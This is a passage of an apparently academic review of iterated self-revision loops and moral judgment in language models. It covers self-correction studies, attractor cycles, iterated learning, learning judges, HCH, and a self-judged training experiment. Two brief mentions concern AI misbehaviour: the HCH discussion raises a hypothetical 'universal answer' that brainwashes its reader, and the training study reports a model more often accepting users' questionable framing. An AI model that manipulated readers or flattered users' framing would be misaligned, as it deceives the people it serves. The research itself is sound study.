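*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, looked at what changes in the text. It ran Mistral 7B for five rounds on multiple-choice questions and ten rounds on toxic sentence openings. In one run, the model wrote that the goalkeeper Hope Solo had been suspended for calling Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". In the second round it repeated the sentence and added that many people found the remark toxic and that she had apologised. In the third it repeated all of this, including the insult, and added a comment on the effect of her behaviour.

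The researchers examined 300 such questions and found a similar pattern in 87% of them, in which the model tended to repeat the toxic phrase and add harmless text. The other 13% included runs that gave no meaningful answer, repeated the question, or gave exactly the same answer every time. Few runs were therefore at a fixed point in the strict sense, although average toxicity fell over the rounds. The score may have fallen only because the offensive phrase made up a smaller share of a longer text. Similarly, in the father's case, a model accused of dishonesty would keep "say she is out" and add a paragraph about the importance of honesty.

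The hidden states also changed little. On a scale from 0 to 2, the toxicity signal ranged from about 0.98 at best to 1.03 at worst. When the researchers put the correct answer to a bias question into the instruction, the model answered every question correctly, but its hidden states still showed signs of bias. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that moral self-correction is superficial because instructions help the model find a shortcut to acceptable output while leaving the immoral content inside it largely unchanged.

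The evidence from hidden states is open to objection because a model may have to represent a stereotype to recognise and avoid it, so the signal might persist even after thorough self-correction. The repeated phrases are better evidence because they appear in the answer itself, though it is debatable whether a news report that quotes an insult is toxic.

A model may also improve its answer without being able to tell that it has. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They showed each model two responses from the same run and asked which was less toxic. Mistral-7B chose correctly less often than its self-correction had reduced toxicity, and the other two models gave similar results. A loop that keeps a revision only when such a model prefers it to the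 previous version may discard real improvements.

The same experiments show that a self-correction loop can end well short of what the model could achieve with outside feedback. Mistral-7B's average toxicity score was 0.053 without self-correction, 0.043 after five rounds of correcting itself from its own knowledge, and 0.022 with feedback from another model. On questions about age, the share of unbiased answers was 59% without self-correction, 87% after five rounds, and 99% with outside feedback.

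Changing a model's weights might correct it more deeply than conversation does. Betz and Richardson (2022) trace language models' inconsistent beliefs to the mixing of many people's judgments, as in the doctrinal paradox. Their self-training procedure, inspired by reflective equilibrium, reduced the logical incoherence of a model's beliefs, and the model eventually settled on a new set that they consider epistemically superior. However, more coherent beliefs are not necessarily morally better.

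### Loops that stop by rule

An operator can also set a rule for when the loop stops. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a comparison of prompting methods for moral reasoning, includes a method in which a model decides whether some behaviour is socially acceptable, looks for mistakes in its answer, and answers again. The program stops after three rounds, or earlier if the verdict and the model's confidence converge, with a tolerance of 0.1.

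Stopping when a round leaves the verdict unchanged saves computation, but it can end the process while the model's confidence is still slowly changing. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0 that a daughter's white lie is acceptable, and each round closes 9% of the remaining distance to 1. After one round, its confidence is 0.09 and its verdict is still "unacceptable", so the program stops. If it had continued, confidence would have passed 0.5 in the eighth round and the verdict would have changed.

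*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a different rule. One model judges whether a response violates a set of ethical guidelines, another rewrites whatever caused the violations, and the process repeats until the judge labels the response safe. Repetition is useful because, as the paper notes, a single revision may leave some violations in place or introduce new ones, particularly when a response has several ethical problems. In the father's case, for example, removing the cruelty introduces the dishonesty.

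When a revision loop stops at the first response its judge accepts, every response the judge would accept is a fixed point. If the judge would accept both "let him talk about her" and "change the subject", runs from different starting answers could stop at different ones. The final answer is therefore acceptable to the judge, but the loop may never have reached other answers the judge would also accept.

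The rewriting model also receives its earlier attempts, with an instruction not to repeat any that the judge labelled unsafe. If it follows the instruction, the loop can't return to a rejected response word for word, but it may return to the same advice in different words, for example by replacing "tell him the truth" with "be open with him about her death".

### Definitions that grow without improving

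In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested a form of revision that philosophers have practised since Plato. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample to a definition, meaning a case the definition gets wrong. Another copy then repaired the definition, and the process repeated. The researchers used 20 concepts, including lying, cheating, consenting and forgiving, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each.

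For example, one chain began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself but is still playing a game. The counterexample to the repaired definition was children's make-believe without fixed rules. All five human raters accepted the first counterexample, but four rejected the second because they did not consider such make-believe a game.

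In the longer chains, which ran for 50 rounds, the program chose at random between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at each step. In the shorter ones, Claude Opus 4.5 did all the work for ten rounds. Together they came to 7,200 rounds of counterexample and repair. Claude Opus 4.5 also rated the results, which for the longer chains were as follows:

| Measure | At the start | At the end |
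|---|---|---|
| Average length of the definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Share of counterexamples that were valid | 48% | 9% |

Accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stayed flat, but the definitions kept growing by almost two words per round on average. The loop therefore had not settled after round two, although the accuracy score alone would suggest that it had. The definitions increasingly became lists of special cases, even though the repair instructions ruled out merely listing exceptions.

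The fall in valid counterexamples helps explain this. The prompt called for a counterexample in every round, just as the critique instruction in Constitutional AI called for criticism of harm in every response. By the last round, more than 90% of the repairs responded to objections that the rating model judged invalid. Human raters were stricter, so the true share may have been higher. Validity also fell in Claude Opus 4.5's own chains, from 69% for the first counterexamples to between 17% and 30% from the sixth round on. Drucker and Mahowald also suggest that models may treat a longer definition as a better one.

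Reflective equilibrium also lets someone keep a principle by changing their judgment about a case, which the loop did not allow. Someone who wants to keep the definition of a game can decide that make-believe without rules isn't one, but the repairing model had to change the definition. A long list of exceptions is unsurprising when principles must always be revised to fit cases. The systematicity score in Beisbart and colleagues' model discourages such lists. Constitutional AI has the opposite restriction, since its principles never change.

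For each concept, the researchers identified 12 to 16 conditions that appeared in its definitions and checked which were present in each round. Some conditions came and went. The requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know facts, was added or dropped about four times in a ten-round chain. By contrast, giving up resentment was part of the definition of forgiving in almost every chain. A dropped condition can return without the definition cycling back to an earlier state, because the rest of it may have changed in the meantime.

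In half of the chains, the models saw all the earlier counterexamples and repairs, and in the other half only the current definition. Seeing the history made hardly any difference to the quality of the objections, although we might expect it to stop a model from undoing its own corrections or repeating an objection. In Claude Opus 4.5's chains, 35% of counterexamples were valid with the history and 36% without it. The longer chains also followed similar patterns under both conditions.

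Drucker and Mahowald ran six separate chains per concept with Claude Opus 4.5, and chains for the same concept produced fairly consistent numbers of valid objections. On average, 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbor" were valid and 52% for "to forgive", compared with 15% for "to cheat" and 12% for "mistake". The researchers infer that some concepts are harder to attack than others. But two chains can face the same number of valid objections and still end with different definitions. All the chains also used the same model, so a low percentage may reflect the model's failure to find valid counterexamples as much as a good definition.

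Human philosophers have improved their definitions of some concepts over decades, and Drucker and Mahowald ask why the models did not improve theirs. No people played the game under the same conditions, so the results don't show that people would do better over 50 quick rounds.

### Wordings that alternate

A loop can also end in a cycle even when every round uses the same instruction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row, seeing only the latest version each time. A long sentence can be paraphrased in a huge number of ways, but each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one run with GPT-4o-mini, the filibuster was a "safeguard" that kept senators from "dominating" the minority, then a "protection" that stopped them from "overpowering" it, then a "safeguard"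 against "dominating" again.

Wang and colleagues measured this with

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the edit distance between two texts, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are completely different. A perfect two-step cycle has a τ of 1. The scores ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, so most of these were approximate cycles. A text that hardly changes at all would score highly too. The researchers therefore compared every pair of rounds, and found that even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones, while neighbouring versions differed more.

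The pattern persisted through most of Wang and colleagues' attempts to disrupt it. They switched between four prompts at random, rotated among four models, and made word choice more random until the output became nonsense. Changing 5% of the text after every round lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. Prompting GPT-4o-mini for more varied grammar lowered its τ from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, versions two rounds apart differed by only 0.33, about half as much as a text and its direct paraphrase.

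The program probably strengthened the cycles by generating ten paraphrases at each step and keeping the most likely one, which removed much of the randomness of ordinary conversation. When the researchers picked one of the ten at random or took the least likely, the texts alternated less.

According to Wang and colleagues, the cycles occur because paraphrasing is reversible, so the previous version is always a good paraphrase of the current one. The instruction requires the model to change the text, and returning to the previous version is an easy way to comply. They found similar patterns when models repeatedly polished or clarified a text, made it more formal, or translated it back and forth, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87.

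Moral critiques can be reversible, like paraphrases. When charges of cruelty and dishonesty alternate, a model that must always change its answer can address each charge by undoing its last revision. When the researchers required each paraphrase to differ from the previous two versions, the models fell into a three-step cycle. A model revising moral answers under a similar rule might cycle through three answers instead of two.

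The paraphrases were meant to keep the same meaning, so they are not evidence that moral verdicts would alternate. But they show why an experimenter should record the verdict separately from the wording. A model can alternate between "it would be kinder to say she is out" and "saying she is out would spare him pain" for as long as the loop runs without changing its advice.

### Texts that drift towards a common style

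Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how much of the starting point remains after many rounds. Each copy of a model received a text from the previous copy and was told to rephrase it, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers used six models and 20 human-written texts, and ran five chains of 50 rounds for every combination of model, text and instruction, 1,800 chains in total. In each round, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

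For each combination of model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value.

The slope s is the fraction of an initial difference that remains at the end. If s is 0.2, two texts that start one unit apart end 0.2 units apart on average. Perez and colleagues define the strength of the attractor as 1 − s, here 0.8, and its position as I/(1 − s), the value that the line leaves unchanged. With an intercept I of 0.4, the position is 0.5.

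Strength measures how little a model's judgment still depends on its starting judgment after a given number of rounds. The model described earlier, which rarely switches between forbidding and permitting the white lie, has a strength of 0.26 after ten rounds and 0.78 after fifty, although its switching probabilities never change. Strengths from experiments with different numbers of rounds are therefore not directly comparable.

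The slope was below 1 in every combination, so by this definition every loop had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to near zero almost regardless of the starting text. Attraction was also stronger when the instruction left more freedom. It was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The attractor's position could depend on the model. For instance, texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B.

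A straight line can hide several attractors, however. Suppose starting values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that all runs starting below 0.5 end at 0.3 and the rest end at 0.7. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.6, so the method gives a single attractor at 0.5 with a strength of 0.4, although no run ends there. This may affect some of Perez and colleagues' results. With both Llama3 models, the positivity of the texts ended up clustered around two values, but the fitted line gives only one position.

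If freedom has the same effect on moral revision, an open instruction such as "find what is wrong with this answer" should erase more of the first judgment than a request to fix one specific flaw. But all four properties are features of style, so sharing them would be poor evidence of moral agreement. Runs that start from opposite verdicts on the white lie could become equally polite, positive and easy to read and still give opposite advice.

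The telephone game also shows that one round can be a poor predictor of many. When the models took inspiration from the previous text, Mistral-7B's first texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine rounds Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. A developer who compared only the first revisions would have chosen the model whose texts were more toxic after nine.

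## How far the result depends on the judge

In the telephone game, toxicity fell to near zero almost regardless of the starting text. When the starting point has so little effect, the judge can determine where the loop ends, as in the earlier example of a model whose confidence moves halfway to the judge's assessment in every round. If the judge learns from the verdicts, the starting judgment can change the judge, so the effects of the two are harder to separate.

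### Chains that converge to the learner's prior

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves a theorem about fixed judges in a model of how languages change. In iterated learning, each learner sees some sentences, infers which language produced them, and produces new sentences for the next learner. The paper assumes that every learner follows Bayes' rule and has the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for the possible languages before seeing any data. If each learner picks a language at random according to its updated probabilities, the probability of picking each language converges to its prior probability, whatever the first data were.

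The hypotheses don't have to be languages. Suppose each copy of a model reads one verdict by the previous copy, infers which of two moral principles produced it, and applies that principle to a new case. "Spare people distress" has a prior of 0.6 and "never deceive" has a prior of 0.4. The principles agree on half of all cases, and a copy gives a verdict contrary to its own principle 5% of the time. With these numbers, which come from Griffiths and Kalish's example of two languages, the probability that a copy follows "spare people distress" is:

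| Round | If the first copy follows "spare people distress" | If the first copy follows "never deceive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 0.626 | 0.561 |
| 5 | 0.604 | 0.594 |

The proof is short. Suppose a learner's hypothesis *h* already has the prior probabilities. The data *d* that it produces then have exactly the probabilities P(d) that the next learner would expect before seeing anything. The next learner therefore picks *h* with probability

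Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h), summed over all possible data,

so the prior is a stationary distribution of the chain. The first data are a single piece of information, while the prior influences every round. An individual run never settles, though. It keeps switching between the two principles and follows "spare people distress" about 60% of the time.

The theorem fails if the chain has more than one "sink", a hypothesis that no later learner gives up. If the two principles always led to different verdicts and no copy made a mistake, every verdict would reveal the principle behind it, and the chain would keep its first principle forever. The theorem also assumes that the learners get no information from outside the chain. If they all saw the same outside evidence, the chain would converge to the prior updated on that evidence.

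Griffiths and Kalish warn against treating the prior as innate. It includes everything that makes a learner adopt one hypothesis more readily than another, including what it learned elsewhere and the limits of its memory. In a self-revision loop, these leanings belong to the judge, because the model brings them to every round. So if a chain ends at "spare people distress" 60% of the time, we learn what the model was inclined to accept all along, not whether it was right to accept it.

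The result changes if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. In the example, the long-run probability of "spare people distress" rises from 0.6 to 0.95. A verdict that fits both principles now always leads to the favoured one, whereas under sampling it did so only 60% of the time. The general formula for two hypotheses is

long-run probability = (s + (1 − s)ε) / (s + 2(1 − s)ε),

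where s is the share of cases on which the principles agree and ε is the error rate. The prior doesn't appear in it. Any prior between 0.5 and 0.95 gives the same result here, so a model that favoured one principle by only 51 to 49 would still end up following it 95% of the time. If the principles agreed on only a tenth of cases, the figure would be 76%. A loop that always takes the model's most probable answer can therefore turn a slight leaning into near-certainty.

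It is unclear which of these results, if either, applies to language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains of this kind to estimate models' priors, but cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) uses the estimation of proportions to test whether models sample their answers or choose them deterministically. If a model chooses deterministically, the end of the chain may exaggerate its prior.

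### Models trained on their own text

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applied the theory to models trained on their own output. The study concerns language, not morals. The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. A model wrote 50,000 passages, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, that copy wrote the next 50,000, and so on for ten generations. They restarted from the original model each time so that every learner had the same prior, as the theorem requires.

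The researchers ran the chain on LLaMA-2-7B with five random seeds, which vary the chance events in a run. They measured the differences between runs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. It fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over the ten generations, so the chance differences between runs shrank. But all five runs started from the same kind of text, so this is little evidence about whether the result depends on the starting point.

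A comparison of two starting texts is more informative. One was ordinary English, and a program generated the other from an artificially regular grammar. Guo and colleagues scored how closely similarity of meaning went with similarity of sentence structure. Over ten generations, the score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 for the ordinary text and from 0.52 to 0.33 for the regular one. The gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.02, as we would expect from the theorem. However, two texts with the same score can differ in many other ways. The scores were also still changing when the runs ended. The ordinary text's score fell from 0.38 to 0.31 over the last three generations, and Guo and colleagues estimate that the process would not be 95% complete until generation 17.

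The models' language also got worse as the runs became more alike. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%, and the models wrote "wringed" for "wrung". Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared early. If moral revision worked similarly, rare but justified exceptions might disappear before common rules, but these changes in language don't show that this would happen.

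### Moral labels without human supervision

A pretrained model's leanings may already match many ordinary moral judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested this with models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. A program randomly labelled a few moral claims "true" or "false", then added and changed labels to find a set without contradictions in which each label was likely, according to the model, given the others. It kept changes that improved the set's score on these criteria and occasionally one that didn't, to avoid getting stuck. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, resembles the coherence optimisation of Qiu and colleagues. The model that supplies the probabilities doesn't change during the search, so it is a fixed judge.

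For each of the four models tested, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the labels matched human ones on at least 81% of 2,024 everyday moral claims. Results were uneven on a second benchmark, which divides moral questions by ethical theory. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 65% when it answered each question directly to 86% with the search. Its accuracy rose only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant, which the benchmark classes as utilitarian.

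The initial labels were random, so they can't explain the agreement with human judgments, and neither can logical consistency. If the labels on "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are consistent, reversing both keeps them consistent. The model's pretraining must have favoured one set of labels over its reverse, much as the prior does in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem.

The accuracy scores don't show that different random labels lead to the same end state. Two runs that are each 81% accurate can still disagree on up to 38% of the claims. Agreement with human labels is also a limited standard. The benchmark divided by ethical theory used English-speaking workers in three countries and discarded ambiguous items, so high accuracy on it is weak evidence of how a model handles dilemmas like the father's. The benchmarks were public before developers trained these models, so the models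 may have seen some of the answers.

Alizadeh and colleagues also used the model's verdicts to train a new judge. They first trained a reward model, which scores responses for use in training, on 4,000 examples that the search had labelled. This model labelled the rest of a training set of about 199,000 examples, and they trained the final reward model on the whole set. The final model judged between 71.3% and 75.4% of new cases correctly, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. They trained a new model on machine-generated labels only twice, so the result can't show whether a judge trained repeatedly on its own verdicts would stay close to human ones.

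### Different judges on the same material

The most direct way to measure dependence on the judge is to swap the judge and keep everything else the same. Guo and colleagues came close to this. In some runs, an evaluating model scored each generation's passages, and the program kept the best 70% for training. In others, it kept a random 70% or everything:

| What selected the training text | Score for sentence structure after ten generations |
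|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 |
| Chance | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.48 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.47 |

Selection by a judge made a large difference, and the random selection shows that this was not because there was less text. Replacing the judging model with one from a different family made almost no difference, but both models applied the same criteria, such as whether a reader could answer questions from the passage and whether it contradicted itself. This suggests that a judge's criteria can matter more than which model applies them. Two models might apply moral criteria such as "harmful" or "unfair" less uniformly, because these leave more room for interpretation.

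A model can judge very differently from people who are given the same instructions. In the Counterexample Game, Drucker and Mahowald had Claude Opus 4.5 and five human raters judge the same 60 counterexamples to definitions. Claude accepted 60% as valid, while the human raters accepted 32% on average. Claude disagreed with 108 of the 300 human judgments, and in 96 of those cases it accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

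These numbers imply that when Claude accepted a counterexample, a human rater rejected it 53% of the time. In a loop that revises whenever Claude accepts an objection, a typical rater would consider more than half the revisions unnecessary. The loop might keep revising long after a human judge would have stopped it.

The difference is partly one of strictness. Claude's ratings of each counterexample's importance correlated with the human ratings at 0.59, so the judges largely agreed on which objections were better but disagreed on how good an objection must be to count. An operator could reduce that difference by telling the model to accept only serious objections. The human raters also disagreed among themselves. Any two gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the items, while Claude agreed with individual raters on 57% to 72%. Most of the concepts were not moral ones. Claude Opus 4.5 also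 wrote the counterexamples it judged, which may have made it more lenient.

### A judge that learns from the verdicts

So far the judge has stayed the same throughout a run. Now suppose that developers retrain it between rounds on the loop's own verdicts. In each round, the verdict *v* moves halfway to the judge's assessment *J*, and the assessment moves a tenth of the way to the verdict:

v becomes v + 0.5(J − v)

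J becomes J + 0.1(v − J).

Both updates use the values from the start of the round. If the verdict begins at 0.2 and the judge at 0.8, the run goes as follows:

| Round | Verdict | Judge that learns | Verdict with a fixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.740 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.716 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.706 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.781 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

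The verdict always moves five times as far as the judge, so they meet five sixths of the way from the verdict's starting value to the judge's:

end state = (v₀ + 5J₀) / 6.

With a judge fixed at 0.8, the starting verdict would not affect the final one. With this learning judge, a verdict that starts at 0 ends at 0.667 and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.833, and further rounds don't bring them closer. The verdict and the judge both stop changing when they agree, so any value they agree on is a fixed point.

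An observer could easily miss the effect of a changing judge. The gap between verdict and judge shrinks by 60% per round, compared with 50% when the judge is fixed, so the loop seems to settle faster. The two are also guaranteed to agree in the end, wherever they started, so their agreement is not evidence that the verdict is right, or even that the original judge would have approved it.

Small disturbances also have permanent effects when the judge learns. If a careless critique raises the verdict by 0.06 after the loop has settled, the verdict returns to its earlier value under a fixed judge. A learning judge moves slightly towards the error, and the verdict and the judge both settle 0.01 higher than before. If random errors of about this size occur in every round, their shared value typically drifts by about 0.1 over a hundred rounds, although the two stay close together. This is a simple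 mechanism for the drift that Copp described in people's equilibria.

A small outside influence restores a single end state. Suppose the judge's assessment also moves one hundredth of the way towards a fixed human verdict in each round. At the only fixed point, the verdict and the judge's assessment both equal the human verdict. But the remaining distance to that point halves only about every 83 rounds, so a run of ordinary length would still depend on where it started. Because everything converges to the human verdict, the result now also depends on whose verdict the developers chose.

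### Fixed points of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. A person answers questions with the help of copies of a model, and developers train the model to give the same answers without the person. The improved model then helps the person in the next round. The model is both the thing being revised and part of the judge, because it helps produce the answers it is trained to match.

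Write H(q, π) for the answer that the person gives to question *q* with the help of policy π. Training changes nothing if

π(q) = H(q, π) for every question q.

A policy that meets this condition already gives the answers the person would give with its help. *Humans Consulting HCH*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), describes the ideal version of this process. A man called Hugh consults a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

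The condition can have many solutions. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats the machine's answer, every policy satisfies it. One reader, Richard Kennaway, asked how such a recursion could ever end. Another, Vaniver, replied that Hugh could answer simple questions himself and split complicated ones into parts. There is exactly one solution if the parts are always simpler, the splitting always ends at questions Hugh can answer alone, and he always responds the same way to the same information. The answers to the simplest questions are then fixed, and they determine the answers to the next simplest, and so on.

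The answers to moral questions often depend on one another. Suppose Hugh decides whether the daughter may lie by asking the machine whether a nurse may and copying its answer. He decides about the nurse in the same way, by asking about the daughter. Permitting both lies is a fixed point, and so is forbidding both. But if the initial policy permits only the daughter's lie, the next version permits only the nurse's, and training keeps alternating between the two without settling.

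Any such process must end in a fixed point or a cycle if questions and answers have a maximum length, the person always responds in the same way, and training copies the answers exactly. The maximum length means there are only finitely many policies, as with the ten yes-or-no verdicts earlier. A cycle could still be too long for anyone to notice. Training each version on a random mixture of answers from several earlier versions would break the cycle between the daughter and the nurse, and the policy would end up permitting both lies or neither, depending on chance.

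A reader called cousin_it raised a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, which would also be a fixed point. Christiano agreed that HCH has more than one solution when the chain of questions never ends. He said that ruling out a bad solution would take work, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one by itself. Developers can train only finitely many versions, so the answers to questions that refer back to one another may still depend on the starting model.

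### Training on self-judged moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which a model judged its own moral arguments and learned from the results. They took 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that each involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model, the small Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

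Training rewarded the arguments that won most often. Since one set of weights wrote and judged the arguments, the judge changed at every training step. A penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its original version. The researchers then tested it on moral questions that it had not met in training:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options were reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
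| Replies that gave advice only indirectly | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted a user's questionable framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct morals chosen for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but its judgments didn't become more accurate. In almost half of the conflicts, it still sided with whoever was narrating. A larger model from the same family, not used in the training, also rated the replies as more direct and as accepting the user's framing more often.

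Consistency could rise without validity because the reward didn't measure validity. The logic program established that two duties conflicted but not which was more important, so only the judge's preferences determined what counted as a good argument. Of the stylistic features the researchers measured, the judge most favoured words of obligation such as "must" and "should". These became much more common, while concessions such as "even if" became rarer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise available, the one in the user's message, though they haven't tested this explanation. A model can also pass a reordering test without any moral insight, for instance by approving everything.

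Reordering effects were also easy to reduce without training. With four chosen examples in its prompt, the original model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the order changed, and it sided with the narrator less often (26.8%). However, it accepted questionable framings in 29% of cases. Four random examples reduced the share of changed verdicts to 4.3% but made the model side with the narrator slightly more often than before.

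Training made the model's moral verdicts more stable but its comparisons of arguments less stable. The researchers had it compare human-written arguments that people had rated for quality. On pairs where it gave a clear preference both before and after training, it agreed with the human ratings about equally often (82.4% before and 82.2% after). But the share of pairs in which its preference depended on the order of the arguments rose from 29.9% to 38.5%. A developer who tested only the verdicts would not have noticed that the model had become a less reliable judge.

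In the linear example, a learning judge moves towards the verdicts. This experiment can't show whether that happened to the judge's moral standards, because the human arguments tested how it rated arguments, not its verdicts on dilemmas. The researchers trained one size of model and ran each version of the training once. The results were similar when they replaced the novels with invented dilemmas and when they also trained the model's hidden reasoning, which makes a fluke less likely. But the model judged itself in all three versions, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues say they can't tell whether self-judging caused the change or a fixed judge that rewarded good arguments would have had the same effect.

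## How to test whether separate runs converge

An experimenter has to vary the starting judgment, the order of critiques and the judge independently to avoid the problem that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues faced.

### A crossed design

A crossed design pairs every starting judgment with every order of critiques. For the father with dementia, the experimenter could write four starting judgments: "tell him the truth", "say she is out", "change the subject" and "let him talk about her". Three critiques, about cruelty, dishonesty and what the father would have wanted, can come in six orders. Ten repeats of each of the 24 combinations make 240 runs per judge. Every run counts towards the comparison of starting judgments and the comparison of orders, so there are 60 runs for each starting judgment and 40 for each order.

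The experimenter should write the first answers by hand, because a model that chose its own might never start from the white lie. Each critique prompt should have a fixed wording and allow the model to find nothing wrong.

To measure the effect of the judge, the experimenter repeats all 240 runs with another judge but keeps the same model writing the revisions. More repeats with one judge can't replace this step. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging reduces the noise from items, wordings and repeats, but not the effect of choosing a particular model. That effect can be large. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same material, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences in the material.

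Using the same prompt template for every judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) challenged small models on questions they had answered correctly. When they moved an instruction about the answer's format from the challenge to the original question, one model abandoned its correct answers 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often, on the same 36 questions.

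Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, reduces chance variation but can exaggerate the other effects. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured how often a model changed its verdict on which of two answers was better. At temperature zero, repeated calls to a Qwen model almost always agreed, but the model's dependence on the wording of the prompt rose nearly fivefold. If one wording makes a verdict 52% likely and another makes it 48% likely, the model will give opposite verdicts at temperature zero. The same would happen if changing the order of critiques shifted the probabilities in this way.

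### What to compare

Two runs can end with the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose both end at "let him talk about her", one because nobody should say anything false and the other because this distresses him least. The experimenter can tell them apart with a case that appeared in neither run. For example, a dying woman whose estranged son hasn't forgiven her asks whether he has, and wants a yes or a no. The run that forbids falsehood should answer no, and the one that minimises distress should answer yes.

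The experimenter should put each question about a new case to a separate copy of each finished run, so that one question doesn't affect the next. The model should also answer the questions in a fresh conversation without the revisions. If it gives the same answers there, the runs may agree only because the revisions didn't influence those answers. Repeated runs with the same start and order provide a baseline for the other comparisons. If they agree on 90% of new cases, and runs from different starts agree on 88%, the start makes little difference to the answers.

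Stated principles are harder to compare because the wording varies. One solution is to compare them condition by condition, as Drucker and Mahowald did with definitions. But a model may fit its principles to its verdict. Tennant and colleagues found that models rationalised the user's moral view more in conversations where the user had stated one, especially in the next reply. If a model states a principle in a run but doesn't follow it in a new case, agreement on that principle is weak evidence that the runs converged.

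The choice of measure also affects which factor seems important. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variation in the originality of models' answers but only 4% of the variation in fluency, the number of ideas. Order might similarly change the principles a model gives without changing its verdict. Refusals need their own category, because ten refusals would otherwise look like perfect agreement.

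### Dividing the variance

Suppose a separate model, which doesn't know how a run began, scores each final answer from 0 (the daughter must not tell the white lie) to 100 (she may). We can write each score as

score = overall average + start effect + order effect + interaction + repeat noise.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The overall average is 50. Runs that start from "say she is out" average 62, those from "change the subject" 54, those from "let him talk about her" 46, and those from "tell him the truth" 38. The averages for the six orders are:

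| Order of critiques | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Dishonesty, father's wishes, cruelty | 70 |
| Father's wishes, dishonesty, cruelty | 58 |
| Dishonesty, cruelty, father's wishes | 54 |
| Cruelty, dishonesty, father's wishes | 46 |
| Father's wishes, cruelty, dishonesty | 42 |
| Cruelty, father's wishes, dishonesty | 30 |

The start averages differ from 50 by 12, 4, 4 and 12, so their variance is (144 + 16 + 16 + 144)/4 = 80. The variance of the order averages is 160.

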